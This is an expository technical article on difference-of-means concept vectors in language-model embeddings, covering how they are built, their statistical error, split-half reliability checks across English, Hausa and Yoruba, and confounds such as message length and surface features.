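# Difference-of-means concept vectors: what averaging labelled sentences removes, and when one projection tracks a concept

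## How a concept vector is built and how it scores a sentence

A concept vector is a direction in the numerical space in which a language model represents text. Texts with more of the concept should lie further along that direction, so a text's position along it can serve as a score. Researchers have built such vectors for sentiment, truth, political leaning, the size of animals and the date of a speech.

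The simplest way to build a concept vector is to take two groups of example sentences, one positive for the concept and one negative, average the vectors in each group, and subtract one average from the other. This requires no training beyond that of the language model, and it works on any model that returns vectors, including commercial models whose internals are hidden. It is harder to establish whether a sentence's score on this vector measures the concept.

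### Embeddings, dot products and cosines

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a sentence. Each model produces vectors of the same length for every sentence. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used one commercial model that returns 1,536 numbers per text and another that returns 768. Developers train sentence-embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. An individual number in the vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

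Many experiments use hidden states instead. A hidden state is the vector a language model holds for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one of its layers. A sentence usually has many tokens, so the experimenter has to choose how to get a single vector for it. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden state of the last token. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the hidden state of the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because its experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) averages the hidden states of all the tokens.

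The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … It depends on both the lengths of the vectors and how closely their directions match. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If one vector has length one, the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction.

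### The procedure

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, gave the sentence-level version the name Concept Vector Projection. Its steps are these:

1. Embed every example sentence, positive and negative.
2. Average the embeddings within each group. The two averages are the class means, μ⁺ and μ⁻.
3. Subtract: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is the concept vector, and it points from the negative mean to the positive one.
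4. Divide v by its own length ‖v‖ to get the unit vector v̂.
5. Embed a new sentence as e and take the dot product e·v̂. This is the projection score.
6. Standardise: subtract the mean of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation.

They built their sentiment vector from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences, and its scores followed human ratings well enough to compete with purpose-built sentiment models. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) added the sixth step a year later, in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, to compare corpora whose raters had used different scales.

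Standardising the scores keeps the sentences in the same order and adds a meaningful zero point. Raw scores lack one because adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every score by the same constant, even though the sentences haven't changed. However, a standardised score depends on the batch. For example, the same sentence gets a lower happiness score in a batch of cheerful letters than in a batch of obituaries.

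The average score of the positive examples exceeds that of the negative examples by exactly ‖v‖, whatever the labels stand for. The two groups would differ on average even if the sentences were labelled by coin toss, so evidence that a vector tracks a concept has to come from sentences that weren't used to build it. Feuerstein and colleagues ran this kind of control for their time vector, assigning randomly drawn texts to "early" and "late" without regard to date. Vectors built from random texts in the correct date order recovered the chronology much better.

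### A worked example

Suppose a model used only three coordinates and, unlike any real model, each had a plain meaning: sentiment, topic and sentence length.

| | Sentiment | Topic | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive example 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Positive example 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Negative example 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Negative example 2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive class mean | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
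| Negative class mean | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Difference of means | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Unit concept vector | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The difference has length √(1.69 + 0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 1.34, and dividing by that gives the last row. A new sentence at (0.2, 0.9, −0.1) is mildly positive and has a high topic value. Sentiment contributes about 0.19 to its score, topic 0.07 and length −0.02, for a total of 0.24. Standardised against the scores of these five sentences, which have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.61, its score is about 0.23.

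A perfect sentiment direction, (1, 0, 0), would have given a score of 0.2, so the error looks small. The concept vector is only about 14 degrees from that direction. Topic nearly cancelled because each group had one sentence on each side of zero, but length did not cancel because the positive examples happened to be longer.

Small leaks can still reverse a ranking. A second sentence, at (0.25, −0.9, −0.1), is slightly more positive than the first but sits at the other end of the topic scale. It scores only 0.15, clearly below the first, because of the topic coordinate that had "nearly cancelled". How much a leak matters depends on its size in the vector and on how widely the new sentences vary along that coordinate.

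### Where the method came from

The idea started with single words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed difference between word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) opens its history with that result, but cautions that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test and under 30% on a larger, later one.

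If the difference between opposed words is meaningful, other words can be placed along it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the part of the embedding space that represents gender, and then to reduce the bias in words like "nurse". *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) described essentially the present algorithm for words. It averages the vectors of a set of positive words and a set of negative ones, subtracts the second average from the first, and scores any other word by its cosine with the result.

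They also measured how the choice of example words affects AUROC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A sentiment axis built from only "good" and "bad" reached 0.924. One built from "happy" and "evil" reached 0.672, and the average over 100 such pairs was 0.782. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word raised the average to 0.806, so averaging over more words helped less than choosing the right pair.

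Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *Semantic projection* that individual word pairs are poor guides to the direction they share. Their line for size averaged the nine differences between the vectors for {large, big, huge} and those for {small, little, tiny}. Across the features they studied, a single such difference had a mean cosine of 0.533 with the average of the other eight, an angle of 57 degrees.

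Averaging all nine differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average of the small words from the average of the large ones, because each word appears in the sum equally often. The same holds for matched pairs, as Feuerstein and colleagues point out for their time axis. Pairing can help an experimenter choose well-matched examples, but once the examples are fixed, how they are paired doesn't affect the vector.

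The choice of examples also determines which concept the line measures. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, replaced the adjectives with objects. For animal size, their line ran from rat, rabbit and bird to lion, giraffe and elephant. In word vectors trained on nature articles, this line had a correlation of 0.93 with human size ratings, compared with 0.56 for the line between adjectives. Lines between objects did better on 18 of 24 features and tied on five. The test sets had only ten animals and ten vehicles, but the pattern is consistent.

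In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognises a zebra. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal responses to striped images from its responses to random ones. They called the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They mainly used it to test whether nudging the network's internal state in that direction made "zebra" more likely. They also describe projecting an image onto a line between two concepts, which is closer to scoring. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes a later variant that drops the linear classifier and subtracts the mean response to one set from the mean response to the other.

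The difference of means became one of several standard methods for language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed it from the hidden states of adjectives in template film reviews. Marks and Tegmark computed it from true and false statements and called the method mass-mean probing. Lyngbaek and colleagues then applied it to whole-sentence embeddings, where the aim is more to get a usable measurement of the text than to understand the model's inner workings.

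### How a classifier's direction differs

A classifier such as logistic regression fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. Many researchers treat the weight vector w as the concept's direction. The choice between this direction and the difference of means sometimes seems to matter little. Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.991 between the two in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

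Yet when GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the top and bottom 0.1% of tokens by score, it agreed with the classifier's direction 89% of the time and with the difference of means 80%. That gap is surprisingly large for two directions less than eight degrees apart, though the test covered only these extreme tokens. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), trained linear classifiers were also the most accurate at telling true statements from false, and the difference of means was somewhat less accurate.

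Marks and Tegmark explain why the difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose truth runs along one direction, an unrelated feature runs along another, and the two are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies equally in both groups, it cancels in the subtraction, and the difference of means points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, because the unrelated feature would otherwise disturb the classification. Marks and Tegmark consider this a defect because they want the direction the model uses, and in their experiments the difference of means had the stronger causal effect on the model's answers. The tilt may be an advantage for someone who only wants a score that the unrelated feature doesn't disturb. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected difference of means, equivalent to the Fisher discriminant,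 that makes a similar adjustment.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference of means is a displacement (a step from one place in the space to another), while a classifier's weights are a readout (a rule for turning a position into a number). A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when the units change.

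Go back to the worked example and multiply the length coordinate of every sentence by ten. No information has changed. The difference of means becomes (1.3, 0.1, 3.0), length now dominates the unit vector, and the mildly positive sentence drops from 0.24 to −0.81, not far from the average of the negative examples. A classifier's weight on length would simply fall to a tenth and leave every score where it was. (The penalty on large weights that practitioners usually add spoils this exact compensation.)

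The projection score uses the difference between two means to measure a concept, so it depends on how the model scales its space. This scaling is less arbitrary for sentence embeddings because developers train many of these models specifically for comparison by cosine, but hidden states are not necessarily trained for such comparisons.

### The two assumptions

The score measures a concept only if the concept varies along a straight line. This assumption is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their internal vector space. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

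The claim is false if it covers every feature a network uses, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If it covers only some features, it is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose testing one case at a time, with the model, layer, concept and collection of texts fixed. The concept is linearly represented in that case if some linear function of the vectors predicts its value with an average error below a stated tolerance.

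Scoring by projection requires more than the definition does. The definition allows any linear function, whereas the projection score uses a specific one, the difference of means. The definition also doesn't specify how finely the concept is measured. A vector could separate glowing praise from bitter complaint and still put everything in between in the wrong order. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis in a form closer to what scoring requires, in which the projection should rise steadily with the amount of the property present. A stronger requirement would be that equal steps in the score represent equal steps in the concept.

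The other assumption concerns what averaging removes. Write each embedding as e = m + s·c + r, where m is a constant, s is the amount of the concept, c is its direction and r is everything else about the sentence. Subtracting the class means gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (s̄⁺ − s̄⁻)·c + (r̄⁺ − r̄⁻),

where the bars stand for averages within each group. The constant has gone. The result points along c only if the last bracket is zero, or at least small.

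Lyngbaek and colleagues (2025) assume that, over many sentences, all non-sentiment information disappears as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. To support this, they cite Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, but both of those works get their concept vectors from trained classifiers. Zhao and colleagues do fit a Gaussian, but they fit it to 1,000 classifier directions for each concept, each trained on a different resample of the data. It therefore describes how much the fitted directions vary and gives little information about what remains after averaging embeddings.

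The assumption is also stronger than necessary. The leftover part r only needs to have the same average in both groups, because anything the groups share cancels in the subtraction. It need not be Gaussian or have a mean of zero. In the worked example the averages differ, so the last bracket is (0, 0.1, 0.3). More examples would shrink that 0.3 if the positive sentences were longer only by chance, but not if positive sentences in this corpus really do tend to be longer.

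## Random sampling error and how fast averaging reduces it

Elementary statistics can predict how quickly a larger sample shrinks a chance difference between the groups, such as the 0.3 on the length coordinate in the worked example. The argument that averaging leaves only the concept has four premises:

1. Each embedding is a concept part plus a remainder, e = m + s·c + r.
2. The remainder has the same mean in the positive group as in the negative group.
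3. The examples are independent, so the remainder of one sentence gives no information about the remainder of another.
4. There are enough examples, given how widely the remainder varies.

The decomposition is always possible, because r can be whatever the concept part leaves over. It becomes a substantive claim only with the added assumption that r has the same mean in both groups of sentences. If those means differ, more examples bring the vector closer to a direction that partly reflects something other than the concept.

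Sentences from real texts can easily fail to be independent. Lyngbaek and colleagues (2025) took their 372 example sentences from a corpus of Sylvia Plath's poems, Hemingway's prose, H.C. Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns. Two sentences from the same tale share characters, setting and style, so the second adds less information than a sentence from elsewhere would. If sentences come in clusters of k, and the remainders of two sentences in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, two hundred sentences, ten from each of twenty stories, reduce random error only as much as about 105 independent ones. The loss is smaller when a story supplies sentences to both groups, because part of what its sentences share cancels in the subtraction.

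Nothing in the list requires a Gaussian distribution. For example, a coordinate that is 1 when a sentence mentions the sea and 0 when it doesn't is far from Gaussian. If a fifth of the sentences in both groups mention the sea, both averages approach 0.2 as the number of sentences grows, and their difference approaches zero. An average over 100 sentences typically misses 0.2 by about 0.04, and one over 10,000 by about 0.004. Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal Properties of Centroid-Based Classifiers for Very High-Dimensional Data*, also don't assume Gaussian noise when they analyze classification by the nearest class mean. They assume noise with mean zero, independent examples, finite moments and limited correlation between coordinates, and they allow the noise to differ considerably between the two groups.

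By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent remainders has a roughly Gaussian distribution even when the individual remainders don't. Lyngbaek and colleagues may have had this in mind. But the Gaussian describes the average's remaining error, which shrinks as examples accumulate and never quite disappears.

Both works that Lyngbaek and colleagues cite for the assumption treat this error as a more serious problem than the citation suggests, and neither argues that averaging embeddings removes everything except the concept. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a concept vector, though a meaningless one. They therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random examples, and keep only concepts whose effect on the model's output is consistent. Zhao and colleagues likewise begin with the problem that a concept's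 vector changes with the data and the training run.

### From sample size to angle

Let δ be the difference between the class means that unlimited examples would give, and d the difference computed from the examples at hand. On a single coordinate, the average of n independent values with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. The two groups are separate samples, so their variances add. Summing over all the coordinates gives the expected value of ‖d − δ‖²:

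error = tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the within-class covariance matrices, which describe how embeddings with the same label spread around their class mean. The trace, tr, sums the variances of all the coordinates and equals the average squared distance between an embedding and its class mean.

The formula includes the total spread, tr(Σ), but not the number of coordinates. Many embedding models give every sentence a vector of length one. For these models, tr(Σ) equals 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the class mean, so it can't exceed 1, whether the model returns 768 numbers or 1,536.

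To turn the error into an angle, picture d as δ plus a random step. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to any given direction, provided the spread isn't confined to a few directions. Pythagoras then gives ‖d‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + error, and the cosine between the computed vector and the true difference is

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + error/‖δ‖²)

Suppose the class means are 0.3 apart and each class has a total spread of 0.9. These values are illustrative, though possible for embeddings of length one. With the 204 positive and 168 negative sentences that Lyngbaek and colleagues used, the error would be about 0.0098, compared with a squared gap of 0.09, and the cosine would be about 0.95. With ten sentences of each kind, the error would be 0.18, twice the squared gap, and the cosine would be about 0.58.

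| Sentences in each group | Cosine with the true difference | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 20 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 50 | 0.85 | 32° |
| 100 | 0.91 | 24° |
| 200 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 8° |

Most of the error comes from the smaller group. A thousand positive sentences and ten negative ones give a cosine of 0.71, no better than twenty of each.

The length of the vector is a poor guide to its quality. If someone labelled twenty of these sentences at random, ten each way, the true difference would be zero, but the computed difference would have a length of about √0.18, or 0.42, which is more than the real gap of 0.3.

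Lyngbaek and colleagues (2025) gave no minimum number of examples and suggested studying how stable the vector is with smaller sets. A pilot sample can be used to forecast how many examples are needed. Within each class, the sum of squared distances from the class mean, divided by n − 1, estimates the total spread. Subtracting the estimated squared error from ‖d‖² then estimates the squared gap between the groups. If the result is near zero or negative, the sample is too small to show that the groups differ.

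If an experimenter writes n matched pairs, each with one positive and one negative text on the same topic, the two groups are no longer independent, and the error becomes tr(Cov(Δ))/n, where Δ is the difference within a pair. This is usually smaller than the error from two unrelated groups, because anything the two texts share drops out of Δ. The benefit comes from writing the texts as pairs, since re-pairing the same texts afterwards doesn't change the vector.

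### A test of the 1/N rate

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau examined one half of the error formula. They studied a common setup where labelled examples of the concept are scarce and the comparison group is N examples drawn at random from a large pool. Broden, a popular collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples per concept on average, while unlabelled images are very easy to get.

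They treat the concept examples as fixed, so only the random examples contribute to the variance. For a difference of means, the variance summed over all coordinates is exactly tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance of the random examples. For logistic regression they prove the same 1/N rate, but only as N becomes large and under several further conditions.

Their text experiments used IMDB film reviews, with hand-picked groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. For each value of N from 10 to 300, they built 50 vectors from different random draws, measured how much the vectors varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted the curve a/N + b, where b is the variation that more examples would not remove.

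| Method | First BERT layer tested | Second BERT layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42/N, floor near zero | 3.27/N, floor near zero |
| Logistic regression | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 4.27/N + 0.096 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 3.02/N + 0.298 |

BERT is an older language model, here trained to classify sentiment. The methods can produce vectors of different lengths, so the sizes of these numbers aren't directly comparable. Whether the variance levels off is more informative. Over this range, the variance of the difference of means kept falling as the theorem predicts, while the trained classifiers' variance had begun to level off. In SmolLM2, a newer language model, the variance also fell roughly as 1/N.

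Wenkmann and Garreau also prove that the dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector converges at the same rate. A projection score is such a dot product, so before rescaling, its variance for a given sentence also falls as 1/N. But when they computed the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity to the concept, the variance of that share often stopped falling. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. The percentage of sentences scoring above a cutoff could have the same problem if many sentences score near the cutoff.

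Because the concept examples are held fixed, the vector converges, as N grows, to the difference between the average of those particular examples and the average of random text. This seriously limits what the result means. With the illustrative numbers above, ten fixed positive sentences and unlimited negative ones would leave an error of 0.09. Every run would produce the same vector, but its cosine with the true difference would be only 0.71.

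In an appendix they increased the number of concept examples instead, and the variation also fell, for text, images and tabular data. They caution that a larger set can still be poor if its examples don't represent the concept.

### When small errors in many coordinates add up

Even at an angle of 55 degrees, the vector may rank sentences almost perfectly, because the angle's effect on the scores depends on how new sentences vary.

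Suppose embeddings spread equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ, and suppose that their scores do follow a bell curve. The average positive sentence then outscores the average negative one by ‖δ‖ × cosine, and the difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. Therefore

AUROC = Φ(‖δ‖ × cosine / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

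How much a given angular error lowers the AUROC depends on how many directions share the spread. If 768 coordinates share the total spread of 0.9 equally, σ is only 0.034, and the vector from ten sentences of each kind, with its cosine of 0.58, would reach an AUROC above 0.999. If the same spread lay in just twenty directions, σ would be 0.21. A vector with the same cosine would then reach about 0.72, and even the true difference would reach only 0.84.

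Statisticians have long studied the harmful case under the name noise accumulation. Fan and Fan (2008) wrote *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules* with tumour diagnosis in mind, where thousands of gene measurements come from a few dozen patients. Each coordinate of a class mean may be quite accurate, but a score that uses all the coordinates adds up their errors.

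Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of one, the class means are two standard deviations apart, and each group has 100 examples. The true direction would give an AUROC of 0.92. The computed difference does just as well with ten coordinates. If more coordinates are added that carry no information about the class, its AUROC drops to 0.72 with 1,000 coordinates and about 0.53 with 100,000. Each extra coordinate differs slightly between the two groups by chance, in no consistent direction, and the score includes all of these differences.

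Fan and Fan measure the squared gap between the class means in units of the within-class variance. They prove that if this ratio is small compared with √(p/n), where p is the number of coordinates and n the number of examples, the worst-case error rate approaches that of guessing. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and far more coordinates than examples, and it applies to a rule that first divides each coordinate by its variance.

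Hall and Pham prove that classifying by the nearest mean is close to the best that any method can do in very high dimensions, but their result has the same boundary. They require each coordinate that differs to do so by at least a large enough multiple of (npq²)^(−1/4), where q is the share of coordinates that differ and n is the order of the group sizes. Squaring this minimum and summing over the pq coordinates that differ gives a multiple of √(p/n), as before. Below that boundary the difference of means fails, but in the worst case every other method fails too.

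They also found that sampling error biases the labels assigned by the nearest-mean rule. On average, it adds tr(Σ)/n to the squared distance between a class's computed mean and a new sentence. A class with few or very varied examples therefore looks further away than it is, and the rule assigns too few sentences to it. Their correction subtracts the estimated excess. Because the nearest-mean rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the projection score halfway between the two means, the correction moves the cutoff without changing the ranking of sentences.

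A popular illustration of noise accumulation overstates the danger for labelled means. Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, simulated two classes with 100 examples each and 1,000 coordinates, only ten of which differed between the classes, each by three standard deviations. They plotted the examples along the two directions of greatest spread, which are computed without the labels. The classes separated well with the best two or 40 coordinates and poorly with 200 or all 1,000. For a difference of means on all 1,000 coordinates, however, the squared gap is 90 and the error only 20, which gives a cosine of 0.90 and an AUROC of practically 1.

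Fan and Fan's remedy is to keep only the coordinates on which the groups clearly differ. This suits gene data, where most genes are unrelated to the tumour. It suits embeddings less well, because a concept may be spread over many coordinates, with only a small difference on each.

Sentence embeddings of length one have a capped total spread, so a model with more coordinates isn't automatically noisier. The risk from sampling error is greatest for subtle concepts, whose class means are close together. If the class means in the earlier illustration were 0.1 apart instead of 0.3, the cosine between the vector from 204 and 168 sentences and the true difference of means would be 0.71 instead of 0.95, and getting back to 0.95 would take nine times as many sentences.

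### Building the vector twice

The cosine formula depends on δ, which nobody can observe. A more direct check is to split the examples into two halves, build a vector from each, and compute the cosine between the two vectors. This cosine, usually averaged over many random splits, is called the split-half agreement.

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they roughly cancel in the dot product of the two vectors but still add to each vector's length. The expected agreement is therefore about

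r ≈ 1/(1 + error of one half/‖δ‖²)

The full set has half the squared error of each half. Substituting that into the earlier formula gives √(2r/(1 + r)) for the cosine between the full vector and the direction it would approach with unlimited examples of the same kind. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction, which psychologists have used since 1910 to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves. In the illustration with ten sentences of each kind, the cosine between the halves' vectors would be only 0.20, which gives 0.58 for the full set, as before.

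Related examples have to stay in the same half. If two sentences about the same delayed train fall on opposite sides of the split, the vectors from the two halves will agree partly because both halves mention trains.

### Sentiment vectors in English, Hausa and Yoruba

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied this check to sentiment. For each language they had 100 pairs of short messages, four on each of 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed one. Native speakers wrote the Hausa and Yoruba messages without seeing the English ones. The models were AfroLlama and three versions of Google's Gemma 4, all of which have open weights.

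They used ten topics to choose a layer of each model and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. They randomly split the fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight 100 times, so each vector came from 28 or 32 pairs. They also trained a logistic classifier on the ten topics and tested it on the fifteen. The table gives the range over the four models for the hidden state of the last token. The last column gives the result of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the agreement.

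| Language | Split-half agreement | Classifier accuracy | Implied cosine of the full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% | 0.86–0.93 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% | 0.43–0.76 |

The implied cosines are too high if sentences on different topics still share something, such as a writer. In each language, three people wrote the messages, each covering a separate block of topics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of topic from that of writer. Said and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind the correction may not hold for hidden states.

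The order of the languages is stable within this dataset. When the choice of layer and the measurement were repeated with twenty different divisions of the topics, English ranked above Hausa and Hausa above Yoruba in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. Individual values varied much more. For the smallest Gemma model in Yoruba, agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

Each language has the same number of pairs, so the differences in agreement come from the size of the error relative to the gap between the means. By this reasoning, the smallest Gemma model would need about fifty times as many Yoruba pairs to match its English agreement. This estimate is very rough because the 95% interval for its Yoruba agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30.

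It is unclear why Yoruba does so badly. The models split Yoruba into 2.6 to 2.9 tokens per word, compared with 1.1 for English. Said and colleagues tested whether agreement falls as this number rises and found that it does. But they compared only three languages, so the pattern could equally come from how much Yoruba the models saw in training.

Their main conclusion is that a classifier can predict sentiment where the vector is unreliable. The classifiers did beat chance in every language at the chosen layers, but the Yoruba results only weakly support any strong version of this conclusion, because accuracy there was also poor. AfroLlama in English, with hidden states averaged over all tokens, provides better evidence. Agreement was only 0.46, yet the classifier was right 92% of the time. We would expect this from the AUROC formula when many directions in a space separate the groups. However,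 the trained classifier achieved that accuracy, so the result doesn't show that projection onto the unstable difference of means would do equally well.

The classifier's weights were even less reproducible than the difference of means. When Said and colleagues built both kinds of vector from the same halves, the difference of means agreed better in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and method of reading out the hidden states. In 17 of them, the 95% interval for the advantage excluded zero. For the smallest Gemma model in English, agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the logistic weights. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the difference of means, because they chose the layers to maximise its agreement and tried only one strength of penalty on the classifier's weights. Still, the result is consistent with the variance curves of Wenkmann and Garreau.

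Split-half agreement also gives a baseline for comparing vectors from different sources. Noise lowers the cosine between two estimates of the same direction below 1. If their split-half agreements are r₁ and r₂, the expected cosine is about √(g(r₁)·g(r₂)), where g(r) = 2r/(1 + r). If both agreements are 0.5, the expected cosine is about 0.67.

Said and colleagues used this to compare vectors from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with vectors from English messages translated into those languages. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Sampling error accounts for part of the difference between the vectors. For machine translation, the cosine was below its expected value by more than the 95% interval in seven of fifteen comparisons. For human translation, the intervals were too wide to tell.

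Native messages translated into English and back gave a median of 0.76 and exceeded the expected value every time. The two sets contain the same messages, so their errors are not independent, and the higher values aren't a sign of a better vector.

Split-half agreement can also be high because the vector tracks the wrong property. For each layer, Said and colleagues built a second vector from the difference between long and short message pairs, and rejected the layer if the absolute cosine between this length vector and the sentiment vector reached 0.15. Without this rule, their procedure would have chosen the second layer of AfroLlama for Yoruba, with the hidden states averaged over all tokens. Split-half agreement there was 0.943 on the ten selection topics, far above anything else in Yoruba, but the absolute cosine with the length vector was 0.997, so both halves had produced almost exactly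 the direction of message length. No layer passed the 0.15 limit. When they relaxed it to 0.20, one layer passed, and its agreement on the remaining topics was 0.385.

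## Differences between the two sets of examples that averaging keeps

More examples would not have fixed the Yoruba vector that pointed along message length if one group's messages really were longer.

To see how much such a difference can distort a concept vector, split the remainder r into separate properties, such as topic, formality or whether the sentence is a question. Suppose property j shifts an embedding by a fixed vector uⱼ, and a share pⱼ⁺ of the positive sentences and pⱼ⁻ of the negative ones have it. With unlimited examples, the difference of means is

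μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (s̄⁺ − s̄⁻)·c + Σⱼ (pⱼ⁺ − pⱼ⁻)·uⱼ

The first term is the shift due to the concept. Every other property adds its own direction, multiplied by its difference in prevalence. Even a property that occurs in 35% of one group and 30% of the other leaves a term behind, whatever the number of examples. (For a quantity such as length, the group averages take the place of the shares.)

Suppose the concept shifts embeddings by 1 along a direction v. A surface feature, such as an exclamation mark, shifts them by 2 along a perpendicular direction u and occurs in 70% of the positive sentences and 40% of the negative ones. The difference of means is then v + 0.3 × 2u, or v + 0.6u. Its length is √1.36 ≈ 1.17, so its cosine with v is 0.86.

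A vector with a cosine of 0.86 can still rank sentences wrongly. Scaled to length one, the vector is 0.86v + 0.51u. Adding the concept to a sentence raises its score by 0.86, while adding an exclamation mark raises it by 2 × 0.51 = 1.03, so a negative sentence with an exclamation mark scores higher than a positive sentence without one.

A larger feature shift tilts the vector further towards u and also moves each new sentence further along the tilted vector, so the feature's effect on the score grows with the square of the shift's length. If the feature's shift is b times as long as the concept's and at right angles to it, the feature moves the score (p⁺ − p⁻)·b² times as far as the concept does, which here is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times. If the feature's shift were three times as long as the concept's, a gap p⁺ − p⁻ of about 11 percentage points would be enough for both to move the score equally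 far.

Testing on new sentences from the same source would not reveal the problem. If nothing else varied, this vector would reach an AUROC of 0.88 on them, partly because exclamation marks predict the label in that source. On sentences where half of each group has exclamation marks, it would reach 0.75. The direction v alone would reach 1 in both tests.

Real groups of examples can differ in many ways at once. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, subtracted the mean hidden state of general instruction-following answers from that of answers about biomedical research. They then added the vector to a model's hidden states while it answered 128 unrelated questions, a technique called steering, and had another model name the main concept this introduced into each answer. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, these concepts included immune signalling, mouse models,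 scientific studies and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Biomedicine is broad enough to account for some of this variety, but the traffic is harder to explain. At another layer, a vector made from unsafe and safe answers was instead too narrow. It mostly introduced cyberattacks, which are only one kind of unsafe content.

### What contrastive pairs cancel, and what they add

A contrastive pair is two texts written to differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as "The waiter was charming" and "The waiter was rude". Both mention a waiter, use the past tense and have four words. These shared features cancel when one embedding is subtracted from the other, provided they shift both embeddings equally. With unpaired examples, the effect of mentioning a waiter cancels only approximately, and only if waiters are equally common in both groups.

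*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyzes the ideal case, in which the two texts in every pair differ by exactly the concept's vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector, but some popular alternatives don't. The first principal component (the direction of greatest spread) of the differences is undefined because the differences are all identical. The first principal component of the embeddings can be almost at right angles to the concept's vector because sentences vary more in other ways.

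Real pairs fall short of this ideal because the words that express the concept also differ in other ways. "Charming" is longer than "rude" and a little more old-fashioned. If the wording changes from pair to pair, these incidental differences can average out. If the same phrase appears in every positive text and no negative text, averaging leaves its full effect in the vector. In the worked example, the result would be v + 2u, whose cosine with v is only 0.45. The surface feature would move the score four times as far as the concept would, so these matched pairs would be worse than the unpaired sentences.

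A template that appears identically on both sides is less harmful, because its words cancel. But the formula holds only if each property shifts every embedding in the same way. If the template adds an extra shift w when the text is positive, the difference within every pair contains c + w, and adding more pairs in that template cannot separate c from w.

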